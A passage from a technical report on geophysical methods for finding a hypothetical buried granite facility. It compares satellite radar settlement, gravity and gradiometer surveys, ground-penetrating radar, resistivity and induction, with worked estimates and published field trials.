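Here S(x) is the settlement at a distance x from the centre line and S_max is the settlement directly above the tunnel. The trough half-width i is the distance at which the slope is steepest. The area under the curve is the square root of 2π, about 2.5, times i times S_max. If the ground loses a volume V for each metre of tunnel and all of it reaches the surface, then:

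S_max = V ÷ (2.5 × i)

Engineers express V as a percentage of the tunnel's cross-sectional area and call it the volume loss. Crossrail's *An Investigation of Surface Settlement and Volume Loss Associated with SCL Tunnelling* uses this measure for its railway across London. In clay, i is usually about half the tunnel's depth.

At Willington Quay in north-east England, engineers measured the settlement above a tunnel 4.25 m wide and 13.4 m deep in clay. The trough was 2.2 cm deep after 23 days and 8 cm deep after 504 days. With i at 6.7 m, the formula gives a lost volume per metre of tunnel of 0.37 cubic metres (2.6% of the cross-section) at the earlier date and 1.34 cubic metres (about 9%) at the later one. Slow compression of the clay caused the increase and tends to widen the trough as well, so the true loss was probably larger. Happer and colleagues, who give about 10% as the typical loss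 for pipeline tunnels, concluded that radar should be able to detect such a trough.

### The reference facility's settlement

Granite behaves very differently from clay. Published volume losses for hard rock are scarce, probably because the settlement rarely damages anything, but elastic theory gives a rough value. For a round tunnel under equal pressure from all sides, the volume loss is the pressure divided by the rock's shear modulus, which measures its resistance to changing shape. At a depth of 150 m, the weight of the granite produces about 4 megapascals. With a shear modulus of 16 gigapascals, reasonable for granite with few fractures, the loss is 0.025%. Fractured granite might be four times softer, which would raise the loss to 0.1%.

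Each hall has a cross-section of 300 square metres, so a loss of 0.1% is 0.3 cubic metres per metre of hall. If i is half the depth, or 75 m, which is a guess for rock, the settlement above a single long hall is 0.3 ÷ (2.5 × 75) = 1.6 mm. The troughs of the four halls overlap, and at the middle of the site they add up to 2.8 times the settlement from one hall, or 4.5 mm. The halls are only 200 m long, which reduces this to 3.7 mm. Along Sentinel-1's line of sight, that is 2.9 mm.

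The table gives the same calculation for other volume losses. Its last column compares the movement with the 2.2 mm error for a single persistent scatterer followed for two years, assuming the ground settles steadily over that time.

| Volume loss | Settlement at the centre | Movement along the line of sight | Multiple of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% (granite with few fractures) | 0.9 mm | 0.7 mm | 0.3 |
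| 0.1% (fractured granite) | 3.7 mm | 2.9 mm | 1.3 |
| 0.5% (badly broken rock) | 18 mm | 14 mm | 6.5 |
| 9.4% (Willington Quay clay) | 350 mm | 270 mm | About 120 |

In fractured granite, ground movement at the site would be barely measurable and could not be detected from two images alone. Searching a wide area is even harder. If an analyst divided the region into 150 m squares and flagged each one that seemed to have sunk by at least 2.9 mm, about 9% of the stable squares, or roughly 40,000, would be flagged by chance.

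An analyst can measure a single suspect hill more precisely by comparing it with its immediate surroundings. Radar signals to points a few hundred metres apart pass through nearly the same air, so the comparison removes much of the error from water vapour. Averaging dozens of outcrops reduces the error further. A trough of 3 or 4 mm might then be detectable if the hill is bare.

### Tunnels that drain the rock

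Deep tunnels in hard rock have produced much larger settlements by draining the rock. Water pressure helps to hold fractures open, so when water leaks into a tunnel, the pressure drops and the fractures close slightly over a wide area. *Consolidation settlements above deep tunnels in fractured crystalline rock* (Zangerl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) reports up to 12 cm of subsidence along the Gotthard Pass road in Switzerland, several hundred metres above a highway tunnel. Surveyors found it by conventional levelling. The road had previously been rising with the Alps by about 1 mm a year.

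The closest comparison with the reference facility is a water tunnel for a Swiss hydroelectric scheme. *Surface subsidence and uplift above a headrace tunnel in metamorphic basement rocks* (Strozzi, Delaloye and colleagues, 2011) reports InSAR measurements of about 4 cm of sinking above the tunnel between 1995 and 1997, and attributes the movement to drainage 200 to 400 m below the surface. After the builders lined the tunnel with concrete, the ground rose by about 1 cm. The sinking was easily measurable with InSAR and more than ten times the 2.9 mm calculated for the reference facility.

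InSAR can also detect slower movements. Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread surface subsidence measured with satellite SAR interferometry*, found 1 to 12 mm of movement a year above the 57 km Gotthard Base Tunnel between 2003 and 2010. Archived images showed none in the same places between 1992 and 2000. *Potential link between mountain subsidence and water discharge from a tunnel* reports that part of a hill in north Iceland sank by about 10 mm in the year to summer 2016, then by about 5 mm a year until 2020. Images from 2004 to 2010 showed no movement there.

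InSAR's ability to detect the reference facility therefore depends more on groundwater than on the size of the halls. A builder who grouts the fractures before digging and lines the halls against water could probably keep the settlement to a few millimetres. A careless builder could cause several centimetres of settlement, which an analyst could find years later in archived images. However, the drained area can be much wider than the tunnel, so the subsidence would help locate the hill but not the halls within it.

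Other activities also lower the ground. *Applications of SAR Interferometry in Earth and Environmental Science Research* describes up to 90 mm of subsidence in two years near a geothermal plant in southern California, where operators were pumping out hot water. *Surface Subsidence Monitoring of Mining Areas in Hunan Province* attributes one funnel-shaped depression to two coal mines and leaves the cause of a neighbouring one unclear.

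### Looking for mines and unknown tunnels

Coal mines are much easier targets, because miners usually let the roof collapse behind them. The 2025 coal study tried to work out the position and size of two mined-out panels in Hebei, China, from six radar images taken over five months. The panels lay 740 and 774 m down and had volumes of about 315,000 and 216,000 cubic metres, similar to the reference facility's volume but about five times deeper. In the study's model, the surface above a wide panel sinks by roughly half the thickness of the coal or more. Above an open granite hall, the volume of sinking at the surface is perhaps a thousandth of the hall's volume. Movement that is too steep can also cause problems. *Investigating Mining-Induced Surface Subsidence in Mountainous Areas* attributes the loss of coherence in some of its images to either summer vegetation or excessively steep movement.

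The coal study's panels were already on the mine's plans. *Combined PS-InSAR Technology and High-Resolution Optical Remote Sensing* (2023), an older paper, comes closest to a real search. It looked for people digging coal illegally under their own houses in a village in Shanxi, China, using 20 PALSAR images from 2006 to 2011. The method flagged houses that sank unusually fast compared with their neighbours. It found two illegal mines, with an accuracy rate of 40% and a detection rate of 66.67%, which would fit two correct finds among five flagged sites and one missed mine. The sample is tiny, and conditions were favourable because the workings were shallow and the houses themselves were good radar scatterers.

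No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used InSAR to find a tunnel that the analysts did not already know about. InSAR claims about known sites also need checking. In its *February 2026 Newsletter*, GEOAI called several InSAR analyses of Fordow, the buried Iranian enrichment plant that the United States bombed in June 2025, questionable or unclear in their methods.

### Mount Mantap

On 3 September 2017, North Korea set off its largest nuclear test under Mount Mantap. *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) reports radar measurements of up to 3.5 m of sideways ground movement and about 0.5 m of sinking above the site.

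After a test explosion under a mountain, researchers could not measure the ground movement from radar phase, because the blast had destroyed coherence over about 9 square kilometres. Instead, they matched the pattern of bright and dark spots in high-resolution images from before and after the test, and measured how far each part had shifted. This method is accurate to about a tenth of the image resolution, or roughly 5 to 11 cm here, so it can measure movements of metres but not millimetres. By fitting a model to the movement, they located the explosion to within 50 m horizontally and estimated its depth at about 450 m below the summit. The slope of the entrance tunnel suggested a depth of 600 to 700 m.

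Suárez and Berrocal (2019), in *The Potential use of Interferometric Techniques in the Location and Size Estimation*, proposed that inspectors could use free Sentinel-1 images to narrow a search area of 1,000 square kilometres. They compared images from 28 August and 19 September 2017 and reported a crescent of subsidence about 0.4 m deep. The disturbance was obvious, but its depth is less certain, because 0.4 m of subsidence would produce more than ten closely spaced fringes in an area where Wang and colleagues had lost coherence.

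Mount Mantap is a poor guide to finding a quiet facility. Wang and colleagues' model implies a total volume change there of about 10 million cubic metres, whereas the reference facility would lose 240 cubic metres at a volume loss of 0.1%.

### Radar echoes from adits and signs of surface work

Radar might also detect the entrance. A pulse that enters an adit can reflect off something inside and come back out, so its echo arrives late. An adit 150 m long delays the echo by a microsecond. Ordinary processing treats every echo as coming from the surface, so it smears this one across the image. Happer and colleagues proposed adding the expected delay to the calculation, which brings the adit into focus as a bright spot and blurs the ground. Searchers do not know the adit's length in advance, so they must repeat the processing for each plausible value.

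Happer and colleagues tested this only in a small computer simulation and recommended trying real radar data next. No published trial seems to have followed. The angle from orbit looks unfavourable. A wave from Sentinel-1 would hit the floor of an 8 m high tunnel within about 6.5 m of the entrance, then have to bounce more than 20 times to travel 150 m, losing energy to the rough walls each time. Happer and colleagues wanted a radar near the ground, which means mounting it on an aircraft. Even then, a closed steel door or a sharp bend would block the signal.

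Loss of coherence, a nuisance when measuring settlement, is useful for detecting surface work. Wheels and diggers move stones and soil by centimetres, which destroys the coherence between two radar images even if the ground looks the same in a photograph. Bare desert normally stays coherent, so a newly used track shows up as a dark line on a coherence map. Removing the reference facility's 650,000 tonnes of granite in 20-tonne trucks over two years would take about 45 loads a day, or more than 500 between one Sentinel-1 pass and the next. In forest or ploughed fields, the surroundings are also incoherent, so the track doesn't stand out.

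Changes in echo brightness are simpler to use and have worked at a real site. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined six years of Sentinel-1 images of Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that Iran is building in granite near Natanz. Heavy construction lasted until April 2024, followed by a quieter period. From January 2026 the radar echo strengthened along every road at once, while optical images showed less bare soil. CSIS interpreted this as a shift from digging to paving and fitting out. Sharper optical photographs from July 2026 supported this interpretation, showing new concrete on the roads and shrinking heaps of excavated rock. However, the analysts already knew where to look because Iran had announced the project in 2020. They also could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that centrifuges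 were already inside.

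## Gravity surveys for buried voids

The missing rock weakens gravity above a facility even if the ground there never sinks. On level ground above the reference facility, with its 650,000 tonnes of missing granite, the reduction peaks at about 0.13 milligal (130 microgals), or one part in eight million of the Earth's gravity. A good stationary gravimeter can measure a tenth of that, but hills, soil and ordinary variations in the rock cause much larger differences.

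### How much a void weakens gravity

Air weighs almost nothing, so an air-filled void in granite is about 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre less dense than the surrounding rock. If the void floods, the difference falls to about 1.7 tonnes per cubic metre.

Two formulas give the effect directly above a void. For a tunnel much longer than its depth:

Δg = 2πGρR² ÷ Z

For a compact void:

Δg = GM ÷ Z²

Here G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density of the missing rock, R the tunnel's radius, Z the depth of the centre and M the missing mass. A long tunnel's effect therefore weakens more slowly with depth than a compact void's. With density in tonnes per cubic metre and lengths in metres, the tunnel formula gives 42 × ρ × R² ÷ Z microgals.

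Each hall of the reference facility has the same cross-sectional area as a round tunnel of radius 9.8 m. A hall of unlimited length would produce an anomaly of 72 microgals at the surface, but a hall 200 m long produces 40. At the centre of the site, the two inner halls contribute 38 microgals each and the two outer halls 26 each, totalling 128. The compact formula gives 190, which is too high because it places all the missing rock at one point directly below the instrument. A concrete lining 0.3 m thick would add back about 40,000 tonnes and reduce these figures by about 6%.

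The anomaly, or departure from the expected value, is broad, falling to half its peak about 160 m from the centre and to less than 10 microgals at 400 m. The access tunnel adds a narrower anomaly. If the tunnel is 8 m high, it produces only 15 microgals at a depth of 150 m, but 115 microgals where its centre is 20 m down. A line of stations near the entrance could therefore show the tunnel almost as clearly as the halls.

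### A microgravity survey

The usual gravimeter contains a small mass on a spring, which stretches slightly less where gravity is weaker. The survey team marks out a grid of stations, for example 441 stations spaced 50 m apart across a suspect square kilometre. At each station, an operator levels the gravimeter and averages its readings for a few minutes to smooth out ground vibration. At 50 stations a day, the grid takes about nine working days.

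Gravimeter readings also drift during a survey. The tidal pull of the Moon and Sun can shift them by about 0.2 milligal within a day, which is more than the whole signal from the halls, though astronomers can predict it well. The spring inside the gravimeter also stretches slowly. The operator therefore returns to a base station every hour or two, fits a line through the readings taken there and subtracts it from the others.

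Atom gravimeters, which time the fall of a cloud of atoms, drift much less than spring gravimeters. *Joint gravity survey using an absolute atom gravimeter and relative gravimeters* (2025) lists one model's drift as 1 microgal a day and its standard deviation as below 5 microgals. *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (2026) describes a survey of 24 square kilometres in which an atom gravimeter provided the daily reference for two spring gravimeters.

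The analyst then removes the causes of variation that have nothing to do with a void:

- Gravity increases towards the poles, by about 0.8 microgal per metre at middle latitudes.
- Gravity decreases by 309 microgals for each metre the instrument is raised. The extra rock beneath a higher station adds some of this back, about 113 microgals per metre in granite, which leaves 196.
- A nearby hill pulls the instrument's mass slightly upwards, and a nearby valley lacks rock that would have pulled it down. Both lower the reading, and the analyst calculates by how much from an elevation map.
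- Deep geology produces a smooth slope across the whole grid. The analyst fits it to the outer stations and subtracts it.

On open ground, the largest error usually comes from uncertainty in station height. Keeping this error to 10 microgals in granite requires knowing each station's height to within 5 cm, which takes surveying equipment or the best satellite positioning. *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* puts the effect of a 50 cm height error at about 125 microgals, as much as the entire anomaly of the reference facility. Older public data are worse. *Falcon vs FTG* (van Galder, 2023) examined about 11,000 ground readings from Victoria, Australia, and found height errors averaging 1.32 m. These errors amount to 410 microgals, so a searcher could not find the reference facility in an archive of this quality.

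### From an anomaly to a shape

The last step is inversion, finding an arrangement of missing mass that would produce the measured map. A quick version assumes a compact void, whose depth is 1.3 times the horizontal distance from the anomaly's peak to the point where it falls to half its peak value. For the reference facility, this gives a depth of about 210 m instead of the true 150 m, because the four halls are spread out and widen the anomaly. The compact-void formula then gives a missing mass of about 850,000 tonnes, about 30% too much.

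Computer models can fit more realistic shapes, but they cannot remove the ambiguity, because many different arrangements of mass produce the same gravity at the surface. A wide, shallow void can look like a deep, compact one. The total missing mass is less ambiguous, because it can be calculated by adding up the anomaly over the whole surface, whatever the void's shape. But about a third of that sum for the reference facility comes from more than 400 m from the centre, where the signal is weaker than the errors. With a good map, an inspector could estimate how much rock is missing and where its centre is, but would find it much harder to tell four halls from one big cavern at the facility's depth.

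### Greater depth, hills and uncertain density

Happer and colleagues put the limit of modern gravimeters at about 10 microgals when stationary and about 1 milligal on moving vehicles and aircraft. They thought very careful use might improve the stationary limit tenfold. With its halls at 150 m, the reference facility produces a peak anomaly thirteen times the stationary limit and about an eighth of the moving one. At 300 m the peak drops to 43 microgals, still four times the stationary limit. It reaches 10 microgals at a depth of about 650 m, deeper than nearly all the known sites in the National Research Council's survey.

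Those depths are for flat ground and uniform rock. If the halls are instead under a hill 100 m high, the analyst has to know the hill's density to correct for its gravity. An error of 0.03 tonnes per cubic metre, about 1%, can produce a false difference of up to 0.126 milligal between the summit and the foot, which is as large as the facility's whole signal. An error of 0.1 tonnes per cubic metre can produce a false difference of up to 0.42 milligal.

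Analysts often estimate a hill's density from the gravity data, by choosing the value that makes the corrected map stop following the shape of the hill. This works well for ordinary hills. But if the halls lie under a rounded summit, the missing rock has nearly the same effect on the data as a 1% lower density for the whole hill, so the procedure will remove the facility's signal. Borehole samples would help, if the inspectors are allowed to drill.

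Even on level ground, other features can produce an anomaly as large as the facility's. Soil is perhaps 0.7 tonnes per cubic metre less dense than granite, so a hollow in the bedrock a few hundred metres wide, with about 4 m of extra soil in it, produces an anomaly that large. So does a block of granite 290 m on a side that reaches almost to the surface and is 1% less dense than its surroundings. Natural caves and old mines will also show up as voids. In the 24 square kilometres of the 2026 survey, gravity ranged from about 2 milligals below the reference value to 3 above it, a span about forty times the facility's peak.

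Subtracting a gravity survey made before the digging from one made after it removes the effects of geology and terrain, which stay the same between the two. But inspectors will rarely have precise readings of the right hill from before anyone suspected it.

Ground gravimetry is too slow for wide-area search. A 100 m grid over the 100 km by 100 km region has a million stations. A single team measuring 50 a day would need about 55 years.

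### Gravity gradients

A gravity gradiometer measures how quickly gravity changes over a short distance, usually by subtracting the readings of sensors a metre or less apart. Subtraction makes it much better suited to a moving platform than a gravimeter, which cannot distinguish its own acceleration from a change in gravity. A mild bump in an aircraft produces an acceleration of a tenth of the Earth's gravity, or about 100,000 milligals. The bump accelerates all the sensors in a gradiometer equally, so subtracting their readings cancels it.

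Rotating a gravity gradiometer produces a false signal. The patent application *Airborne gravity gradiometers* states that a rotation rate of 30 millionths of a radian per second, or one full turn in 58 hours, imitates a gradient of 1 eotvos. Gradiometers for aircraft therefore use stabilised platforms.

Differentiating the earlier formulas for Δg with respect to distance gives the vertical gradient. It is 2πGρR² ÷ Z² for a long tunnel and 2GM ÷ Z³ for a compact void, so it weakens faster with depth than Δg does. It also rises and falls over a shorter distance, which makes neighbouring objects easier to separate.

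Happer and colleagues used the tunnel formula to calculate how far away a gradiometer could detect a tunnel. In ground of density 2 tonnes per cubic metre, 2πGρ is 839 eotvos, so the gradient is 839 × (R ÷ D)² eotvos, where R is the tunnel's radius and D is the distance from its axis to the instrument, including the flying height. The gradient is 1 eotvos when D is √839, or about 29, times the radius. A tunnel of 5 m radius is therefore detectable from 145 m, for example by an aircraft 100 m above the ground when the tunnel is 45 m down.

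The rule's arithmetic is correct, but it overstates what can be detected in two ways. It counts a signal as measurable when it only equals the detection limit, and it ignores the time available to measure it. The tunnel's signal in that example is about 140 m wide, which an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second crosses in a little over two seconds. Instruments average their readings to reduce noise, but averaging over a longer stretch of flight would blur out the tunnel's signal.

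The table gives the calculated peak signals of the reference facility. The tunnel formula would overestimate them because the halls are short.

| Position of the instrument | Distance to the halls' centres | Gravity anomaly | Vertical gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, halls 150 m deep | 150 m | 128 microgals | 12 eotvos |
| On the ground, halls 300 m deep | 300 m | 43 microgals | 2.5 eotvos |
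| Aircraft at 60 m, halls 150 m deep | 210 m | 78 microgals | 5.9 eotvos |
| Aircraft at 100 m, halls 150 m deep | 250 m | 58 microgals | 4.0 eotvos |

### What airborne gradiometers achieve

Happer and colleagues put the detection limit of shipborne and airborne gradiometers at 0.5 to 1 eotvos, and suggested that drones carrying them could reveal the presence, shape and size of a facility. According to *Airborne Gravity Gradiometry in The Search for Mineral Deposits* (2015), the first airborne gradiometer survey was in October 1999, six months after their study, when BHP Billiton's Falcon instrument flew over a mining district in New Brunswick, Canada.

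Errors published since then are larger. *Results from FALCON Airborne Gravity Gradiometer Surveys* (2013) compares Falcon's readings over an Australian test site with a detailed ground survey and reports an error of 5.6 eotvos. At 60 m above the ground, a half-metre error in the aircraft's height accounts for less than 2 eotvos of this. With a detection limit of 5.6 eotvos, the maximum detection distance falls from 29 tunnel radii to 12. The tunnel of 5 m radius is then detectable from about 60 m, so an aircraft flying at that height would miss it at any useful depth.

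Van Galder, who works for the company that operates Falcon, reports a better noise figure of 1.9 eotvos from a 2018 survey in Victoria. For FTG, a rival instrument derived from a US Navy submarine system, he gives 9.2 eotvos from a 2012 survey in Newfoundland. He split each survey into odd and even flight lines, made a map from each half, and took half the standard deviation of the difference between the two maps. This test also picks up geology that lies between the lines, so Newfoundland's geology may explain part of the difference between the two figures. The lines were 500 m apart, which is too far to be sure of crossing the reference facility's anomaly.

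Van Galder also compared Falcon's gravity values with the Victorian ground readings and found that they differed by 1.41 milligals. Three errors explain only part of this difference: 0.33 milligal for Falcon, 0.65 for the scatter of the ground readings and 0.41 for their heights. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 0.84 milligal. Van Galder explains almost the whole difference only because he adds the errors directly.

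Measurement error is a bigger obstacle to a wide-area search than flying time. Covering the 100 km by 100 km region in lines 250 m apart takes 40,000 km of flight, or about 185 hours at 60 metres a second. But at 60 m above the ground the reference facility produces a signal of 5.9 eotvos, hardly more than the error at the Australian test site. If the analyst divided the region into 250 m squares and flagged every one that reached this value, random error alone would produce about 23,000 false alarms, or 14% of the empty squares. With an error of 1.9 eotvos there would be about 150, so the number depends heavily on which error figure holds over the terrain being searched. Variations in the rock would add more false alarms in either case.

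### Quantum gradiometers on the ground

The best-documented detection of a tunnel with a quantum sensor is from Birmingham, England. *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) describes a gradiometer that uses lasers to cool two clouds of rubidium atoms to a few millionths of a degree above absolute zero, then drops them, one a metre above the other. Three laser pulses split the wave associated with each atom into two paths, turn the paths back towards each other and recombine them. The share of atoms that ends up in each of two energy states depends on how strongly gravity accelerated the cloud. The same laser beams strike both clouds, so vibration affects both results alike, and subtracting one from the other removes its effect and gives the gradient.

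The team took readings every half metre along an 8.5 m line on a road between two multistorey buildings. A service tunnel 2 m wide and 2 m high ran below the road, with its roof about a metre down. They returned to a base station between positions, as in any gravity survey. The tunnel's signal was about 150 eotvos and the average error about 18, which gives the reported signal-to-noise ratio of 8. Inversion located the tunnel's centre to within 0.19 m horizontally. It estimated the depth at 1.89 m, with a range of 1.3 to 4.2 m that again reflects the depth ambiguity.

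The researchers knew the tunnel was there. They had building plans, checked them with ground-penetrating radar, and modelled the effects of nearby basements and walls. The survey was a good test of the sensor, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown tunnels.

*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Wuhan, China, that came closer to a real investigation. The researchers had noticed an underground entrance in a wood behind their institute and suspected a civil defence tunnel. An ordinary gravimeter showed one dip of about 150 microgals. They then drove a minivan carrying an atom gradiometer along a 16 m line and found two separate dips, which did not fit a simple tunnel. A week later the building's managers let them in, and they found a basement room next to a water reservoir,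 both within about 0.6 m of the surface. They calculated a water depth of 1.81 ± 0.23 m from the gradient readings, and a direct measurement gave 1.85 m.

In the laboratory, the Wuhan instrument is about six times as sensitive as the Birmingham one and reaches a resolution of 0.49 eotvos after 7,000 seconds of averaging. In the wood, two surveys on successive days differed by 14.6 eotvos on average and by up to 32.5. Wind of 3 to 5 metres a second rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and levelling took up to five minutes per point. The Earth's rotation also disturbed the falling atoms by an amount that depended on the van's heading. At the worst heading, turning the van by one degree changed the reading by 17.4 eotvos, so the team always parked it at the heading where a small turn had the least effect.

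These gradiometers are the wrong choice for the reference facility, whose gradient at the surface is 12 eotvos, less than the Wuhan survey's day-to-day scatter. Small features near the sensor would also hide the facility's signal. One cubic metre of missing soil 1.5 m below a gradiometer gives about 70 eotvos, six times the signal of the four halls. The same hole changes a gravimeter's reading by only 5 microgals, compared with 128 for the halls. The older, cheaper gravimeter therefore works better for deep halls under level ground, while the gradiometer is worth using over shallow tunnels.

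Stray and colleagues expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years. The Wuhan laboratory figure suggests that the lower end of that range was realistic. Greater sensitivity will shorten the measurement time at each station, but it won't reduce interference from soil, cellars and hills.

### Quantum sensors on the move

Moving quantum gravimeters have not yet overturned the 1 milligal limit of 1999. The strongest recent result is from Q-CTRL, an Australian company that builds them. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one on a 29 m ship in the Coral Sea. On repeated runs along a 280 km route, the readings differed by about 0.67 milligal from point to point, while the runs as a whole agreed to within 0.16 milligal. The instrument resolved features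 about 300 m wide that the satellite gravity map did not show. The signals from those features were 15 to 40 milligals, more than a hundred times the reference facility's peak signal.

The same team tried the sensor on a road at 100 km/h, where repeated measurements agreed to only about 6.3 milligals, nearly fifty times the facility's signal. Part of the problem is the vehicle's speed, because travelling east adds to the Earth's rotation and makes everything on board slightly lighter, by 14.6 milligals for each metre per second at the equator. To detect a 0.13 milligal anomaly there, the survey would have to measure the vehicle's eastward speed to better than a centimetre per second.

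Measuring gravity from aircraft is harder still. Hillig and Schilling (2026) want to fly a quantum gravimeter, but in *Advancing airborne gravimetry with quantum technology (AeroQGrav)* they were still simulating its measurements. The University of Birmingham's *Quantum sensor for gravity gradiometry successfully validated at sea* reports gradiometer readings from a ship under way in harbour and in open water.

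A slower platform may suit buried sites better. *Field Deployment of a Differential Quantum Gravimeter on a Robotic Multi-Physics Platform* (Capponi, Sampietro and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor trials of a quantum gravimeter on a robot. A robot that stops at every station keeps the accuracy of a stationary reading and saves the operator's time, though someone still has to measure the ground height to within 5 cm.

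## Radar, electrical and seismic surveys of the ground

Survey teams can also send radio pulses, electric current or vibrations into the ground and record what comes back, whereas a gravimeter only measures the gravity already there. These surveys can locate a shallow tunnel to within about a metre, but the ground weakens the signal in both directions.

### Ground-penetrating radar

A ground-penetrating radar has two antennas, usually on a cart that an operator pushes along. Every few centimetres, one antenna sends a short radio pulse into the ground and the other records the echoes. An echo forms wherever there is a change in permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Relative permittivity is 1 for air and about 6 for granite, so the wave reflected from the roof of an air-filled tunnel in granite has (√6 − 1) ÷ (√6 + 1), or about 42%, of the arriving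 wave's amplitude.

The pulse spreads out in a wide cone, so the radar picks up a tunnel before and after passing over it. If the roof is at depth d, the cart is a horizontal distance x from the tunnel and the pulse travels at speed v, the echo returns after

t = 2 × √(d² + x²) ÷ v

In moist loam, the radar wave speed v is about 0.085 m per nanosecond. A tunnel roof 1.05 m down then returns an echo after 25 nanoseconds from directly above and after 34 nanoseconds from 1 m to the side. Plotted against the cart's position, the echo times form a hyperbola with its peak over the tunnel. The analyst fits the curve to find v, which converts time into depth. A pipe also produces a hyperbola, and *Advances in electromagnetic techniques for subsurface infrastructure detection* (Afrasiabi, Rahimzadeh and Keshavarzi, 2025) points out that radar cannot determine what a buried object is made of.

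A radar can separate two surfaces if they are at least about a quarter of a wavelength apart. That is 8.5 cm for a 250 MHz antenna in loam and 1.2 m for a 25 MHz antenna in granite. Operators accept the coarser resolution of lower frequencies because they usually reach deeper.

The depth radar can reach depends even more on how well the ground conducts electricity. Conductive ground turns the pulse into heat, weakening it by roughly 1,640 ÷ (ρ × √ε) decibels per metre, where ρ is the resistivity in ohm-metres and ε the relative permittivity. Suppose a radar can lose 60 decibels to absorption, a thousandfold drop in amplitude, and still register the echo.

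- Wet clay has a resistivity of about 20 ohm-metres and a permittivity of about 16, so it absorbs 20.5 decibels per metre. The pulse crosses the ground twice, so the limit is 60 ÷ 41, or 1.5 m.
- Fairly dry granite, at 1,000 ohm-metres, absorbs 0.67 decibels per metre, which gives a limit of 45 m.

Granite ten times more resistive would in theory allow a depth of 450 m, deeper than the reference facility, but the actual depth would be less because a longer path spreads the pulse more thinly and every water-filled fracture scatters some of it. A metre of wet clay on top of the rock would also use up 41 of the 60 decibels.

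Field results fall in a similar range. At one Ohio site with suspected voids, the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that radar penetrated less than 5 feet (1.5 m), and power lines and guardrails added interference. In limestone elsewhere in the state, penetration was more than 50 feet (15 m). The Army engineers McKenna, Kelley and colleagues warn in *Utilizing Seismic/Acoustic Sensors to Protect Secure Facilities from Underground Intrusion* that the geology around a tunnel can rule out radar.

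### Machine interpretation of radar images

Reading radar images is slow, and two analysts may disagree about the same one. Software trained on examples has detected pipes, but few radar images of secret tunnels exist to train it on. In *Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring*, Junaid, Khan and Ahmed (2026) avoided this problem by training a neural network only on images of ground without a tunnel. The network learns to compress each image and rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error marks a possible tunnel. Counting errors only at depths where a tunnel could lie reduced missed tunnel images from 73 to 18 out of 634.

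The team surveyed farmland in Islamabad, had a tunnel 0.6 m wide and 1 m high dug beneath it by hand, with its roof 0.9 to 1.4 m down, and surveyed the land again. The network flagged all 29 crossings of this one tunnel, while the best rule that involved no learning found 20.

The network flagged 1.9% of the images of ordinary ground, but these images overlap almost completely, so a better measure is the five isolated false alarms in about 115 m of clean ground, or 43 per kilometre. At that rate, a company watching 10 km of pipeline would have about 430 places to check. The result also depends on knowing that some stretches of the new survey are clean, because the team used those to set the alarm level. When they set it from the surveys made before the digging instead, the false alarms rose from 18 images to 231 out of 966. On an irrigated plot nearby, the original alarm level flagged 9.3%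 of the images, and resetting it with a fifth of that plot's survey lines reduced this to 4.2%.

Junaid and colleagues also had two deeper tunnels dug, with roofs at about 1.5 and 2 m. Neither produced a clear hyperbola, so the software had nothing to analyse.

### Electrical resistivity

In a resistivity survey, surveyors drive four metal stakes into the ground, pass a current between two of them and measure the voltage between the other two. If the stakes are in a line at equal spacing a, the resistivity is 2πa × voltage ÷ current. The current flows deeper when the stakes are farther apart. As a rough guide, the survey reaches a depth of about a fifth of the length of the line, so reaching 150 m takes about 750 m of cable. Modern instruments switch automatically among dozens of stakes, and inversion turns the readings into a cross-section of the ground.

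An empty tunnel forces the current to flow around it. When the current flows at right angles to a long tunnel of radius R at depth d, the current at the surface directly above rises by a fraction of about 2 × (R ÷ d)². The rise is 5.6% at a depth of three diameters and 0.5% at ten. Soil resistivity commonly varies by several per cent over a few metres, so only a shallow tunnel stands out.

Resistivity surveys work well in moist ground, where radar performs poorly. Minnesota's road engineers rely mainly on resistivity for this reason, according to the National Academies. A comparison of four methods for the Texas Department of Transportation found resistivity well suited to detecting and locating voids, though it may not measure their size accurately.

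Such anomalies often prove misleading when drilled. *Geophysical Detection of Voids within the Levee, Duck Creek Conservation Area, Missouri* describes a search for rodent burrows under a road along the top of a levee, using 5.9 km of radar lines and 49 m of resistivity lines. The team drilled into the 13 most prominent anomalies and found no air-filled voids. A more recent void-detection report for MoDOT, Missouri's transport department, recommends working in phases with several methods and checking selected targets directly.

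### Induction and skin depth

Alternating current in a wire loop creates a changing magnetic field, which induces currents in the ground without any stakes. A void disturbs these currents, and a detector on the surface measures the change in the field. The field weakens as it goes down, and Happer and colleagues give the skin depth, the distance in which it falls to about 37% of its strength, as

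δ = 500 × √(ρ ÷ f)

Here δ is the skin depth in metres, ρ is the resistivity in ohm-metres and f is the frequency in hertz. A skin depth of 150 m requires about 11,000 Hz in granite of 1,000 ohm-metres, but only about 220 Hz in clay of 20 ohm-metres. Lower frequencies go deeper, but at these frequencies the field diffuses through the ground like heat, so a deep object appears broad and blurred.

Happer and colleagues cite a rule from oil and mineral prospecting that a void is detectable from the surface to a depth of about three times its diameter, provided it is no more than a few skin depths from the source. The 5.6% disturbance may explain this depth limit.

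In the 1990s a contractor, Advanced Power Technologies, claimed to have extended the limit by a factor of two or three. Its method used about 100 frequencies, from roughly 0.5 to 50 kHz, and a new algorithm to combine them. The company presented two trials:

- In Alaska, it located an abandoned mine tunnel 2.5 m in diameter and 25 m down, in uniform rock of about 1,000 ohm-metres. It used frequencies from 800 Hz to 12 kHz, and the estimated depth was almost exactly right.
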